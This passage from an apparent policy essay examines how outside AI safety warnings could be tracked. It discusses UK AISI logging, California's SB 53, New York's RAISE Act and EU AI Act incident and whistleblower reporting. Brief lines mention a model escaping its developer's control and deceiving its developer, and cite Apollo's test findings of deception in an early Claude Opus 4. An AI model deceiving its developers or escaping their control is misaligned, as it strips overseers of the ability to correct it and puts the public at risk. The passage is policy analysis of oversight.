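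Even these records have weaknesses. The investors chose which companies to approach and probably avoided hopeless cases. In the second study, the investor's own staff decided what counted as a success. An investor with an embarrassing record would also be less likely to open its files. Neither study can show what the companies would have done without the letters, although the dates in the files show whether the letter or the change came first.

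UK AISI could probably assemble something similar by logging each weakness it reported, the date, the lab's reply, and whether a later test confirmed the fix. An academic with access could publish the totals without naming a lab or describing an attack. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report already compares models without naming them. Labs might object to a full log because it would include the reports they ignored.

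### What the new laws will reveal

Safety reporting laws leave companies less choice over what to publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The public will therefore learn that an evaluator was involved, but companies need not reveal what the evaluator advised or whether they followed the advice. They may also redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions.

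SB 53 also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The narrow definition covers events such as a catastrophe, or a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it, so Apollo's findings about the early Claude Opus 4 would not have counted. Most private successes prevent an incident, so they leave nothing to report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymous totals.

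The law's whistleblower provisions may matter more. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic danger, send anyone who raises one monthly updates on the company's response, and report the concerns to directors and officers every quarter. If companies comply, each will build up a dated file of internal objections and the company's responses, much like the files the shareholder researchers read. But the file will stay inside the company unless a lawsuit or leak makes it public.

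New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. A new state office will publish annual reports. Neither state requires a company to disclose that it changed a product because of a private warning. A company that rejected such a warning would also have nothing to disclose unless harm followed.

European regulators will see more than American ones but will publish little of it. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that signed the Act's code of practice also send the office a detailed report on each such model, including reports from outside evaluators where confidentiality terms allow. The companies must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.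 Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so a European researcher who wanted to compare evaluators' warnings with the models companies later released would need the AI Office to grant access to the reports.
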